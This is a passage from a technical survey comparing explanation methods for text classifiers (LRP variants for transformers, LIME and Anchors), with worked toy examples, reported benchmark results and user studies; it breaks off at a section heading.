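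Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, removed that restriction by splitting the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so half goes to the values and half to the attention weights. The weights' half continues back through the softmax to the queries and keys, and from there to the words that produced them.

For example, suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, both tokens have the value 5, and the resulting output of 5 has relevance 5. CP-LRP gives the two values 4 and 1. AttnLRP gives them 2 and 0.5, and sends the other 2.5 to the weights. Its softmax rule is

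R(Z_i) = Z_i × (R(A_i) − A_i × Σ_k R(A_k))

where Z_i is the number that enters the softmax for token i and A_i is the resulting weight. Here the rule gives zero for both tokens. This makes sense, since shifting attention between two equal values would not change the output, but it also means that 2.5 units of relevance disappear. Arras and colleagues defend such losses by comparing the softmax to a neuron with a constant, because it produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero.

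### A test with a known answer

Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than the alternatives on several models, including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral. In 2025, Arras and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop AttnLRP, published a more detailed comparison. They used sentences where a language model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. At least one noun of the opposite number separates the subject from the verb, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would often be wrong. They explained the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, and used only sentences where the model chose correctly. If the model's choice depended on the subject, a good explanation should rank the subject highly.

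They used about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences for each model and identified the subjects with an automatic parser. The competing methods included the size of the slopes and ALTI-Logit, which also divides up the score and holds attention weights fixed but does not trace the score back through a transformer's feed-forward blocks, the layers that process each token separately. They left out integrated gradients because a user who does not know the right answer has no criterion for choosing the baseline. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens.

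| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Size of slopes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.8 | 77.5 | – | 77.5 | 8.0 |
| BERT-large | 56.0 | 64.1 | – | 55.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8 | 70.5 | 86.7 | 59.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3 | 77.9 | 88.5 | 57.9 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0 | 88.4 | 69.0 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 61.4 | 27.5 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both methods that hold attention fixed. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the three families have mostly similar components. Without an explanation, a user can't tell from these results which version to choose for a new model.

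Simply multiplying the slope by the input did no better than random on GPT-2 small, and on the Llama models it put the subject in the top two for only about 37 percent of sentences. The LRP versions differ only in how they treat a few kinds of layer, so the rules for those layers make a large difference.

Even the best methods assign less than half of their positive relevance to the subject. This isn't necessarily an error, because a word like "these" also reveals whether the subject is plural, and BERT also receives the words after the verb as input. The parser can identify the subject, but it can't show how much a model relied on it.

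### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

Another way to compare the two versions is to check them against the effect of removing words. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this for BERT sentiment classifiers on short sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on longer IMDB film reviews. It computes leave-one-out scores by blocking the network's attention to one token at a time, then correlates each method's attributions with those scores.

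They also removed tokens in order of relevance. Removing the least relevant tokens first should preserve the output, while removing the most relevant first should lower it quickly. The "deletion gap" in the table is the difference between the two, and a larger gap means a better ranking.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
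| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. You et al. attribute the difference mainly to AttnLRP's softmax rule and suggest two reasons. When the inputs to a softmax are all close to zero, it spreads attention evenly, and LRP then distributes relevance for a pattern that no word caused. When the inputs are large but similar, attention is also even, and the local slopes that the rule relies on don't show how much would change if one word were removed. Consistent with this, holding attention fixed only in the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised the correlation to 0.55, compared with 0.29 for only the first six.

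CP-LRP and leave-one-out agree partly by construction. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum, for which the epsilon rule and leave-one-out give the same result. In the toy classifier, treating "not" as the gate likewise gives "good" its leave-one-out score of −0.2.

The deletion gaps also cast doubt on leave-one-out as the standard for faithfulness, because both LRP versions match or exceed its gap on SST and have about twice its gap on IMDB. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so removing any one word may change little even when the words matter together. You et al. also acknowledge that blocking a token may produce an out-of-distribution input. The low correlation of integrated gradients with leave-one-out would therefore not be decisive alone, but its deletion gaps were also by far the worst in the table. Of the two LRP versions, AttnLRP did slightly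 better on deletion on SST and CP-LRP did on IMDB.

### Word positions and automatic rules

Both transformer versions ignore the position of each word, which is one of the network's inputs. BERT adds numbers encoding each word's position to its embedding, and Llama models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that when positions enter at the input, leaving out their relevance violates conservation. The paper's version, PA-LRP, extends AttnLRP by sending part of the relevance to the positions in each layer and adding the positive amounts to each word's total.

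Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP on a seven-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 model, fine-tuned to classify IMDB reviews, by adding and removing tokens in order of relevance. PA-LRP beat AttnLRP on all four of their measures. On one measure, where the ideal score is 1, PA-LRP scored 0.796, AttnLRP 0.779, and relevance from positions alone 0.771. They take the last score as evidence that AttnLRP misses an important signal.

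However, the improvement depends on how the relevances are combined. Without the step that collects only positive contributions from each layer separately, PA-LRP did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. This experiment therefore does not show that accounting for positions improved the ranking, though doing so may be right in principle.

A more practical obstacle is that programmers have had to write new LRP code for each new architecture. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) instead define rules for the 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, that make up all networks. Standard software discards some of the numbers LRP needs, such as the inputs of an addition, because computing slopes doesn't require them. Their program, DynamicLRP, waits to divide the score at such a point until it can reconstruct the missing numbers from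 elsewhere in the network.

The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and sound. In a question-answering test, the token with the highest relevance was inside the model's chosen answer in 97.5 percent of cases for RoBERTa and 98.6 percent for Flan-T5. This test is useful for checking the software but is a weak test of the explanations, because a method could pass it by highlighting the answer without showing why the model chose it.

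Researchers now use LRP for more than explaining labels. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to find neurons in multilingual models that matter for a particular language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses AttnLRP to measure the relevance of tokens in models that process both text and images. Researchers have not settled which of the two transformer versions to use. *Playing the network backward* cites DAVE, a 2026 method for image transformers that holds attention fixed, as CP-LRP does.

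### The same function with different relevances

The main theoretical objection to LRP is that it violates implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this in 2017 with two small networks that arranged their ReLU steps differently. You and colleagues showed that AttnLRP's rule for products has the same defect, using the product of three numbers:

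f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂x₃, with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4

The output is 24. In a network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃, LRP first divides the 24 equally between x₁x₂ and x₃, then divides the 12 for x₁x₂ equally between its two factors, so x₁, x₂ and x₃ receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. In a network that computes x₁(x₂x₃), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out assigns 24 to every input in both networks, because setting any factor to zero makes the output zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns 8 to each input.

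The toy classifier has only two factors in its product, but rewriting its formula has a similar effect:

F = 0.5 − 0.2n + g × (0.4 − 0.6n)

This is the same function, including at all values between 0 and 1. For "not good", the bracket and its product with g both equal −0.2. Equal splitting gives half of that, −0.1, to "good" and the other half to the bracket. The epsilon rule then splits the bracket's −0.1 into −0.3 for "not" and +0.2 for the constant 0.4. The total for "not" is still −0.5, but the total for "good" is now −0.1 instead of +0.1. The rule for products and the classifier's outputs are unchanged, so the sign for "good" depends only on whether the bracket is multiplied out.

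You and colleagues also tested the effect in a trained network, a simple attention model without a softmax that recognised handwritten digits. They built two versions with the same weights, which differed only in the order in which they multiplied three matrices. AttnLRP's attributions for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, while those of integrated gradients were identical. Integrated gradients still disagreed with leave-one-out scores, with a correlation of −0.37, compared with 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP on the two versions. Ordinary transformers don't allow this reordering because they apply a softmax between the multiplications, so the size of the effect in BERT or Llama is unknown.

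One possible reply is that an explanation should depend on how a network computes its output, because a faithful explanation describes what the model did, and two networks can reach the same output by different steps. If one classifier has a neuron that detects "not good" as a phrase and another combines the two words only at the end, descriptions of how they work should differ. Lee and Millan Arias likewise count LRP's close connection to the architecture among its strengths.

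This reply justifies some differences between attributions, but not the ones in these examples. Multiplying x₂ by x₃ first gives x₁ twice the relevance of x₃ only because the convention halves relevance at every multiplication. It does not make x₁ twice as important, and programmers may choose the order purely for speed. Defending LRP as a description of a network's internal steps would require showing that its relevances follow those steps. Conservation cannot show this, because every result for the toy classifier in this section satisfies it.

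For someone who wants to know how the words affect the output, the dependence on implementation is an error. You et al. suggest reducing it by treating a whole attention block as a single step, much as earlier work merged neighbouring layers in image networks, but they have not developed such a rule. Until someone does, a user can at least compute both CP-LRP and AttnLRP, which takes one backward pass each, and distrust the sign of a word's score when the two methods disagree on it.

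## LIME: fitting a simple model around one text

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a black-box method. It runs the classifier on thousands of altered versions of the text and fits a simple model, called the surrogate, that approximates the classifier's outputs. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. Someone has to choose which altered texts count and how much, rather than a path, as in integrated gradients, or a rule for each layer, as in LRP. This choice can also change the sign of a word's attribution.

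### The algorithm

LIME first represents a text with d distinct words as a list of d ones. An altered version of the text has a zero for each missing word. The classifier may use embeddings or any other input, but the surrogate uses only the ones and zeros. In the standard software, all occurrences of a word share one entry and are removed together. LIME therefore can't give different attributions to two occurrences of "good", even if only one follows "not".

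The program creates each altered version by picking a random number between 1 and d and deleting that many randomly chosen words. It then records the classifier's probability for the label in question. It creates 5,000 versions by default, according to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), a mathematical study of the software.

Versions closer to the original count more. Ribeiro and colleagues give version z of text x the weight

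π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a measure of distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls as texts get further away. For text, D is the cosine distance between the two lists of ones and zeros. It depends only on the share of words deleted: if s of the d words are gone, D = 1 − √(1 − s/d). The software uses 2σ² in place of σ² and sets σ to 0.25. A version that has lost a quarter of its words then has a weight of 0.87. The weight is 0.50 after losing half, 0.14 after three quarters and 0.0003 when no words are left. Deleting "not" reduces the weight no more than deleting "the".

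LIME then looks for the surrogate h that minimises

Σ_z π_x(z) · (f(z) − h(z′))² + Ω(h)

where f is the classifier and z′ is the list of ones and zeros for z. The sum is the weighted squared error of the imitation. The surrogate is linear, so it adds a constant and one coefficient for each word present. Ω(h) is a penalty for complexity, which for text is zero if h uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Because finding the best K words exactly is too slow, Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. Ordinary least squares then computes the coefficients of the selected words.

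### "Not good" under different weights

The text "not good" has only four versions, so a program can query all of them. If all four count equally, the best linear surrogate for the toy classifier is

h = 0.65 − 0.5n + 0.1g

The coefficients equal the attributions from integrated gradients, because the best linear fit also splits the negation term evenly. But as the table shows, the surrogate's predictions are wrong for all four texts, since no linear function can represent a term that applies only when both words are present.

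| Text | Classifier | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, empty text ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

As the weight of the empty text goes to zero, the surrogate can match the other three versions exactly. The coefficient for "not" moves to −0.8 and the coefficient for "good" to −0.2, which are the words' leave-one-out scores. The default kernel comes very close to this. If each version counts once, the kernel gives the empty text a weight of 0.0003, and the coefficient for "good" is −0.199.

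Both surrogates are correct about the texts they were fitted to. Adding "good" raises the score by 0.1 on average over texts with and without "not", but lowers it by 0.2 next to "not". The kernel width determines whether LIME describes the effect of small changes to this text (narrow kernel) or average behaviour over many fragments of it (wide kernel).

The number of times LIME draws a version matters as much as its kernel weight. Every random draw removes at least one word, so LIME never draws the full text. A surrogate fitted only to the other three versions would give "not" a coefficient of −0.2 and "good" a coefficient of +0.4, and would predict 0.7 for "not good", which the classifier scores at 0.1. The result for a very short text therefore depends on whether the program adds the original to the sample and how much weight it gets.

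### What theory says about longer texts

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows, leaving aside the step that selects K words. For a long text and a wide kernel, a word's coefficient is roughly proportional to the difference between the classifier's average output over versions that contain the word and the typical value of this average for the text's other words. This is a sensible measure of importance, although it relies on the classifier's output for texts missing about half their words, and many of these texts are out-of-distribution.

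They also proved that LIME, like integrated gradients, satisfies the linearity axiom, and used this to check LIME on models simple enough that the right explanation is obvious. One was a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gives "food" the largest coefficient, "about" and "everything" large ones, and all other words coefficients near zero. For a linear classifier, LIME gives each word a coefficient about 1.36 times its contribution to the classifier's score, so it ranks the words correctly. The results of a hundred runs of the default software on reviews with about 30 distinct words agreed well with the formulas.

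These results are reassuring, but they don't cover neural networks. The proof that the coefficients converge also doesn't help in choosing a sample size, because the number of samples it requires grows with d⁹ and with exp(10/σ²). For 30 words and the default width, it requires more than 10⁸⁰ samples, though 5,000 were enough in the experiments.

The theory also doesn't determine which width to use, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. They find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

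*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect in artificial data with eight numerical features. A decision tree used three of the features to divide the data into regions, and a different set of three determined the label within each region. With default settings, LIME mostly picked the features that separated the regions. When the researchers sampled ten times closer to one data point, LIME found the three that mattered there. They advise users to choose the sampling range deliberately.

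### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers that people can read directly. They trained sparse logistic regression models and decision trees on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, limiting each prediction to at most ten words. LIME then listed ten words for each test review, based on 15,000 samples. On average, the lists included over 90 percent of the words the classifier had used, for both kinds of classifier and both collections. A greedy method that removed the most influential word, one at a time, did much worse on decision trees, where deleting a single word often leaves the prediction unchanged.

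Deleting many words at once therefore finds some words that leave-one-out scores miss. The test was easy in other respects, because it did not check the signs or sizes of the coefficients or penalize wrong words in the list. Both kinds of classifier are also close to the simple cases in which LIME has been proved to work.

A second experiment simulated users who distrust certain words. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting those words changed it. The simulated user tried to identify these predictions by removing the same words from LIME's surrogate. LIME did better than the three alternatives for all four classifiers, which included a random forest that used word embeddings. However, correctness was judged by deleting words, which favours a method fitted to deletions.

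For the studies with people, Ribeiro and colleagues started with the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not be useful elsewhere. They then tested both on new web pages, 819 about Christianity and 819 about atheism.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
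| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier had the higher test accuracy. Crowd workers without training in machine learning saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with up to six words in each explanation. They then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. Workers were good at identifying the cleaned classifier, and did better with LIME than with the greedy method. They also did better when a program picked messages whose explanations together covered the most important words than when it picked messages at random.

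The greedy method also helped people choose correctly, so this experiment is better evidence that showing influential words helps than that LIME's regression does. People could also easily recognise that relying on a word like "Posting" was a flaw.

In another study, ten workers read explanations from the original classifier and marked words for removal. The researchers retrained the classifier without each worker's words and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers did not know these pages existed. The three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work in total. When the program picked the messages, workers removed about 200 words over those rounds.

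In the last study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, but a second look alone seems unlikely to account for a change this large.

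In all of these studies with people, the original classifier had a serious flaw that the researchers knew about. The studies therefore show that LIME can help people find a shortcut, but not how often it leads them to suspect a sound classifier.

### Different answers from the same text

Deleting words from a text with 30 distinct words can produce more than a billion versions. LIME queries the classifier on 5,000 of them, usually a different 5,000 in each run. *Green LIME* (2025) calls the resulting instability the most frequent criticism of the method. For very short texts, a program could eliminate the sampling noise by querying every version, since a text with 12 distinct words has only 4,096.

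How much LIME's explanation varies between runs depends on the text and the classifier. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on messages from newsgroups about electronics and cryptography, asking for three words each time. For one message, it returned "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. They considered this explanation credible, but two of the three words look like shortcuts, since Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider. For another message, LIME selected mostly uninformative words. The classifier may really have relied on them, so this isn't necessarily an error. In a similar test on messages about religion, different runs sometimes selected different words.

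These classifiers were naive Bayes models, which are much simpler than neural networks. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They kept the text and the model fixed, varied the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 84.0 percent on descriptions of medical symptoms and 82.0 percent on a second collection, but only 71.5 percent on the longer IMDB film reviews. Many of the runs used fewer than 5,000 samples, so two runs at the default would probably agree more closely. The researchers also found that the variation shrank as the number of samples rose, and they argue that earlier work greatly overestimated the instability by using only 500 samples.

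Selecting K words adds to the problem, because a tiny change in the data can determine which of two nearly equal words is selected. In *S-LIME* (2021), 100 runs on one case in a tabular breast cancer dataset had only three features in common. The paper proposes adding samples until a statistical test indicates that the selection is stable, since the number needed is hard to know in advance.

More samples reduce the noise, but as with other averages, halving the random error takes about four times as many. Nearly all the computing time goes into querying the classifier, and *BayLIME* (2020) points out that using fewer queries, the most effective way to speed LIME up, makes the inconsistency worse. In 2016, using 5,000 samples to explain one prediction of a random forest took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. If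 the model is behind a paid interface, each explanation at the default setting means paying for 5,000 queries.

Some of the most alarming figures come from images and don't carry over directly to text. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, compared the 20 most important image regions from runs with different random seeds. Even with more than 2,000 samples, two runs typically shared only 11 or 12 of them. The kernel caused this instability. With the distance measure they used, hiding a single region reduces a sample's weight to about 10⁻⁷, so the penalty that keeps coefficients small dominates the fit and the surrogate is nearly constant.

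The default kernel for text is much gentler. Its weights average about 0.5 per sample, for a total of around 2,500 over 5,000 samples. The software sets the penalty strength to only 1, so Mardaoui and Garreau treat the penalty as negligible.

Tan and colleagues solved their problem by drawing versions close to the original more often and weighting all draws equally. This approaches the same coefficients as LIME but needs only 200 to 400 samples to give stable results on images. It was also more stable than their version of LIME when they explained a DistilBERT classifier of IMDB reviews. More computation and better sampling can therefore largely reduce sampling noise. Reducing it does not help in choosing a kernel width, because the coefficients settle on different values at different widths.

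### Checking the fit

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear surrogate may not be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate matches the classifier on the sampled texts and showing the result to the user. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, where 1 is a perfect fit.

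Reporting R² would expose many poor explanations. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which used tabular data, LIME's median R² was 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations had an R² below 0.5. A stable explanation can also fit badly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that repeated runs of linear LIME on tabular data were nearly identical, but their R² on a set of California house prices was only 0.297.

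A high R² is less informative, because it measures the fit only on the texts and weights used to calculate it. In the toy classifier, R² is 0.74 with equal weights and almost 1 when the empty text has very little weight. The second surrogate fits better mainly because it has fewer texts to match, and it predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 for the empty text. R² therefore can't determine whether "good" should get +0.1 or −0.2. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found that dividing numerical features into three coarse bins changed LIME's attribution for age by more than its usual noise, but hardly affected the median R².

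LIME's surrogate can also fit well on average but be wrong at the input it is supposed to explain. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, checked this for 160 predictions by small neural networks on tabular data, with outputs from −1 to 1 and five features per explanation. The surrogate's output at the explained input differed from the network's every time. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on one dataset to 0.783 on another. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was over 1, large enough for the surrogate to predict the wrong label. More samples did not help, because the error comes from the objective that LIME minimises.

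Koriche and colleagues instead force the surrogate to match the classifier's output at the explained input. For "not good", with the other three texts weighted equally, this gives "not" a coefficient of −0.6 and "good" a coefficient of exactly 0. The surrogate then matches the output of 0.1 for "not good" but is off by 0.2 on each of the other texts.

Replacing the linear model with a decision tree can avoid the compromise. Sokol and Flach (2020) did this in *LIMEtree*, which they tested on images. If the tree is deep enough, it can match the classifier's outputs on the altered versions exactly. For the toy classifier, a tree that splits first on "not" and then on "good" reproduces all four scores. "Not good" has its own branch with the score 0.1, so the tree doesn't have to divide the negation between the two words. But a complete tree for a text with many words could have far too many branches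 to read.

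## Anchors: words that are enough to fix the prediction

An anchor is a set of words from a text such that, as long as those words stay, the classifier almost always returns the same label when the other words are replaced. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors in 2018 because LIME's coefficients don't show which other texts they apply to. In their example, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad". A reader might then expect "not" to be positive in a sentence containing "not good", where it isn't. An anchor's scope is clear because it applies only to texts that contain all of its words.

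### Precision and coverage

Like LIME, the method runs the classifier on altered versions of the text. The precision of a set of words A is the probability that a version z keeps the label of the original text x when z is drawn at random from the versions that retain every word in A:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z contains A)

Here f returns a label, not a score. Ribeiro and colleagues call A an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95. The complete text always qualifies, with a precision of 1, but it explains nothing. They therefore look for the anchor with the greatest coverage, which is the probability that a version drawn without any restriction contains A:

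maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ 0.95) ≥ 1 − δ

The definition includes the outer probability because a program can only estimate precision from samples. With the paper's δ of 0.05, the program must establish with 95 percent confidence that the precision is high enough.

An earlier version of the method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) described in *Nothing Else Matters*, looked for the shortest set of words that was precise enough. The shortest anchor is often also the one with the greatest coverage. For example, if a program replaces each word with probability one half, a set of k distinct words survives intact in a share 2⁻ᵏ of the versions, so coverage falls as the anchor gets longer. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) instead describes coverage as the share of sentences in a dataset that contain the anchor. This is closer to what a user would want to know,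 but it requires a dataset.

For "not good", suppose the program has a one-half probability of replacing each word outside the candidate anchor, and the toy classifier treats a replaced word as absent.

| Words kept | Possible versions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | "not good", "not" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "good" | "not good", "good" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | "not good" | 1 | 0.25 |

The anchor is "not". The other three methods gave "good" a score anywhere from −0.2 to +0.4, depending on their settings, because they had to divide the negation term between "not" and "good". Anchors produces a rule, not a number for each word, so it doesn't have to divide the term. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat it as a borderline case in their survey of attribution methods.

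The drawback is that an anchor leaves out anything that doesn't affect the label. Next to "not", the word "good" lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.1, but both scores give a negative label, so the anchor omits "good". An anchor can, however, show that a prediction depends on a combination of words. If "not" on its own scored 0.6 instead of 0.3, keeping either word alone would preserve the negative label in only half the versions, and the anchor would be "not" and "good" together. Ribeiro and colleagues found this anchor for a negative prediction by an LSTM.

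### Searching for the words

Most texts have too many subsets of words to test them all. The simplest version of the search starts with no words, tries adding each word in turn, and keeps the one that gives the highest precision. It then adds a second word in the same way, and continues until the precision reaches 0.95.

Estimating precision takes most of the computation, because every sample requires a query to the classifier. A procedure called KL-LUCB concentrates the queries on candidates that are hard to separate and uses few on clearly inferior ones. For each candidate, it maintains an estimate and a range that probably contains the true precision. In each round, it draws new samples for only two candidates: the one with the highest estimate and, among the others, the one whose range extends highest. It stops when the top of the second candidate's range is no more than 0.1 above the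 bottom of the first's. The program then samples the first candidate until its range lies entirely above or below 0.95.

When words are added one at a time, an early mistake can't be undone. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore keep the ten best candidates at each stage and return the qualifying one with the greatest coverage. Because adding words never increases coverage, they drop any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far. In 2018, each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

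### Can people predict the model?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted what a model would do on new cases, before and after seeing explanations from LIME or anchors. Two models used tables of personal data, one to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 and the other to predict whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. The third answered questions about two images, and its explanations consisted of words from the question. None of the tasks used a text classifier such as a sentiment model.

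The students were told to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident. The table shows the results after one explanation. "Answered" is the percentage of cases in which students gave an answer, and "correct" is the percentage of those answers that were right.

| Task | Correct: LIME | Correct: anchors | Answered: LIME | Answered: anchors | Seconds: LIME | Seconds: anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
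| Income | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Rearrest | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| First image | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second image | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 | 11.1 | 3.7 |

Students were much quicker with anchors than with LIME and rarely wrong when they answered, but they answered about half as often. Multiplying the share of cases they answered by their accuracy on those cases suggests that, across all the income cases, they predicted about 43 percent correctly and none wrongly with anchors, and about 61 percent correctly and 28 percent wrongly with LIME. Anchors are therefore better for someone who can decline to answer and wants to avoid mistakes. The figures are unstable, as expected with 26 participants. After a second explanation, accuracy on the income task was 87.4 percent with anchors and 89.9 percent with LIME, while on the rearrest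 task it was 95.8 percent with anchors and 72.9 percent with LIME. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

Hase and Bansal (2020) objected in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that letting people skip cases favours very narrow explanations. They tested 32 undergraduates, required an answer every time, and included equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong, so that guessing the true label would not help. Without explanations, students correctly predicted the output of a sentiment classifier for film reviews about 63 percent of the time. Anchors raised this by 1.7 percentage points and LIME by 1.0, with margins of error of more than 9 points, so the study found no clear benefit from either. On tabular data, LIME produced a clear gain of 11.3 points, while the 5.0-point gain from anchors could have been due to chance.

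One example shows why an anchor may not help. For a review that began "A bittersweet film", the anchor for the positive label was "bittersweet". Students had to predict the label of an edited version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet", along with other changes. The anchor no longer applied, and it gave them no information about the new text because it showed only that "bittersweet" was enough for the original prediction, not whether the word was necessary.

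### What the standard program picks

In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) found that the program Ribeiro and colleagues released differs from their published method. The 2018 paper describes replacing words with similar words of the same grammatical type. By default, the program instead gives each word outside the candidate anchor a 50% chance of being replaced with the placeholder "UNK". It also minimises the number of words in the anchor instead of maximising coverage. Alibi, another software package, uses the same default replacement, according to the *anchor text* page of Seldon's documentation.

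Lopardo and colleagues then worked out which words the method would select if it could search every subset. They assumed a classifier that represents a text by how often each word occurs, multiplied by the word's inverse document frequency. For a word that occurs in N_j of the N texts in a collection, the inverse document frequency is log((N + 1)/(N_j + 1)) + 1, which is larger for rarer words. For this classifier, replacing a word with "UNK" is the same as deleting it.

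Suppose the classifier is linear and labels a text positive if its score is above zero. Each occurrence of word j adds s_j to the score, which is the word's coefficient times its inverse document frequency. If the word occurs m_j times and the anchor includes a_j of these, those a_j always stay and each of the others stays half the time. The average score of the altered versions is then

μ = λ₀ + ½ Σ_j s_j (m_j + a_j)

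where λ₀ is the classifier's constant, and the variance is σ² = ¼ Σ_j s_j² (m_j − a_j). In a text with many different words, the scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the precision is approximately Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding an occurrence of word j to the anchor raises the average by s_j/2. The method therefore takes the words with the largest s_j first, and stops when the precision is high enough.

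This order is sensible but differs from LIME's. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, so a word that occurs three times and adds 1 to the score each time ranks above a word that occurs once and adds 2. Anchors would choose the word that adds 2 first.

Lopardo and colleagues checked the prediction on logistic regression models for three collections of reviews. They measured overlap as the number of words shared by the actual and predicted anchors, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap averaged 0.69 for restaurant reviews but 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. For texts where the classifier's confidence was below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When a classifier is very confident, many different sets of words qualify as anchors, and the program picks one more or less at random. The words in the anchor of a confident prediction may therefore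 be no more important than the words it omits.

For neural networks, Lopardo and colleagues replaced the linear coefficients with the partial derivatives of the network's output with respect to each word's input. They tested networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. The average overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 across all texts, and from 0.68 to 0.83 where confidence was below 0.75. For these networks, a single gradient computation would often approximate the anchors result much faster. Lopardo and colleagues did not test transformers, which take embeddings instead of word counts.

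Repeated words can disappear from the explanation. One example is a classifier that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs m times and the anchor contains only "good", at least one "very" remains with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, which is 0.94 for four occurrences and 0.97 for five. With five, "good" alone passes the threshold and "very" drops out of the explanation, although the positive label still requires both words. Runs of the real program mostly confirmed this. By the same arithmetic, "good" qualifies as an anchor for the toy classifier's negative label in a text with five "not"s and one "good".

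The method also returns only one sufficient reason when there are several. If a classifier returns "positive" for any text that contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad", the anchor for a text with all three words is "good". LIME gave large coefficients to all three words of a rule with the same structure. The program's approximate search can also include words that have no effect. Lopardo and colleagues set a linear classifier's coefficient for "indie" to zero, yet the word appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors from 100 runs, although a search of every subset would have excluded it.

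### What the guarantee covers

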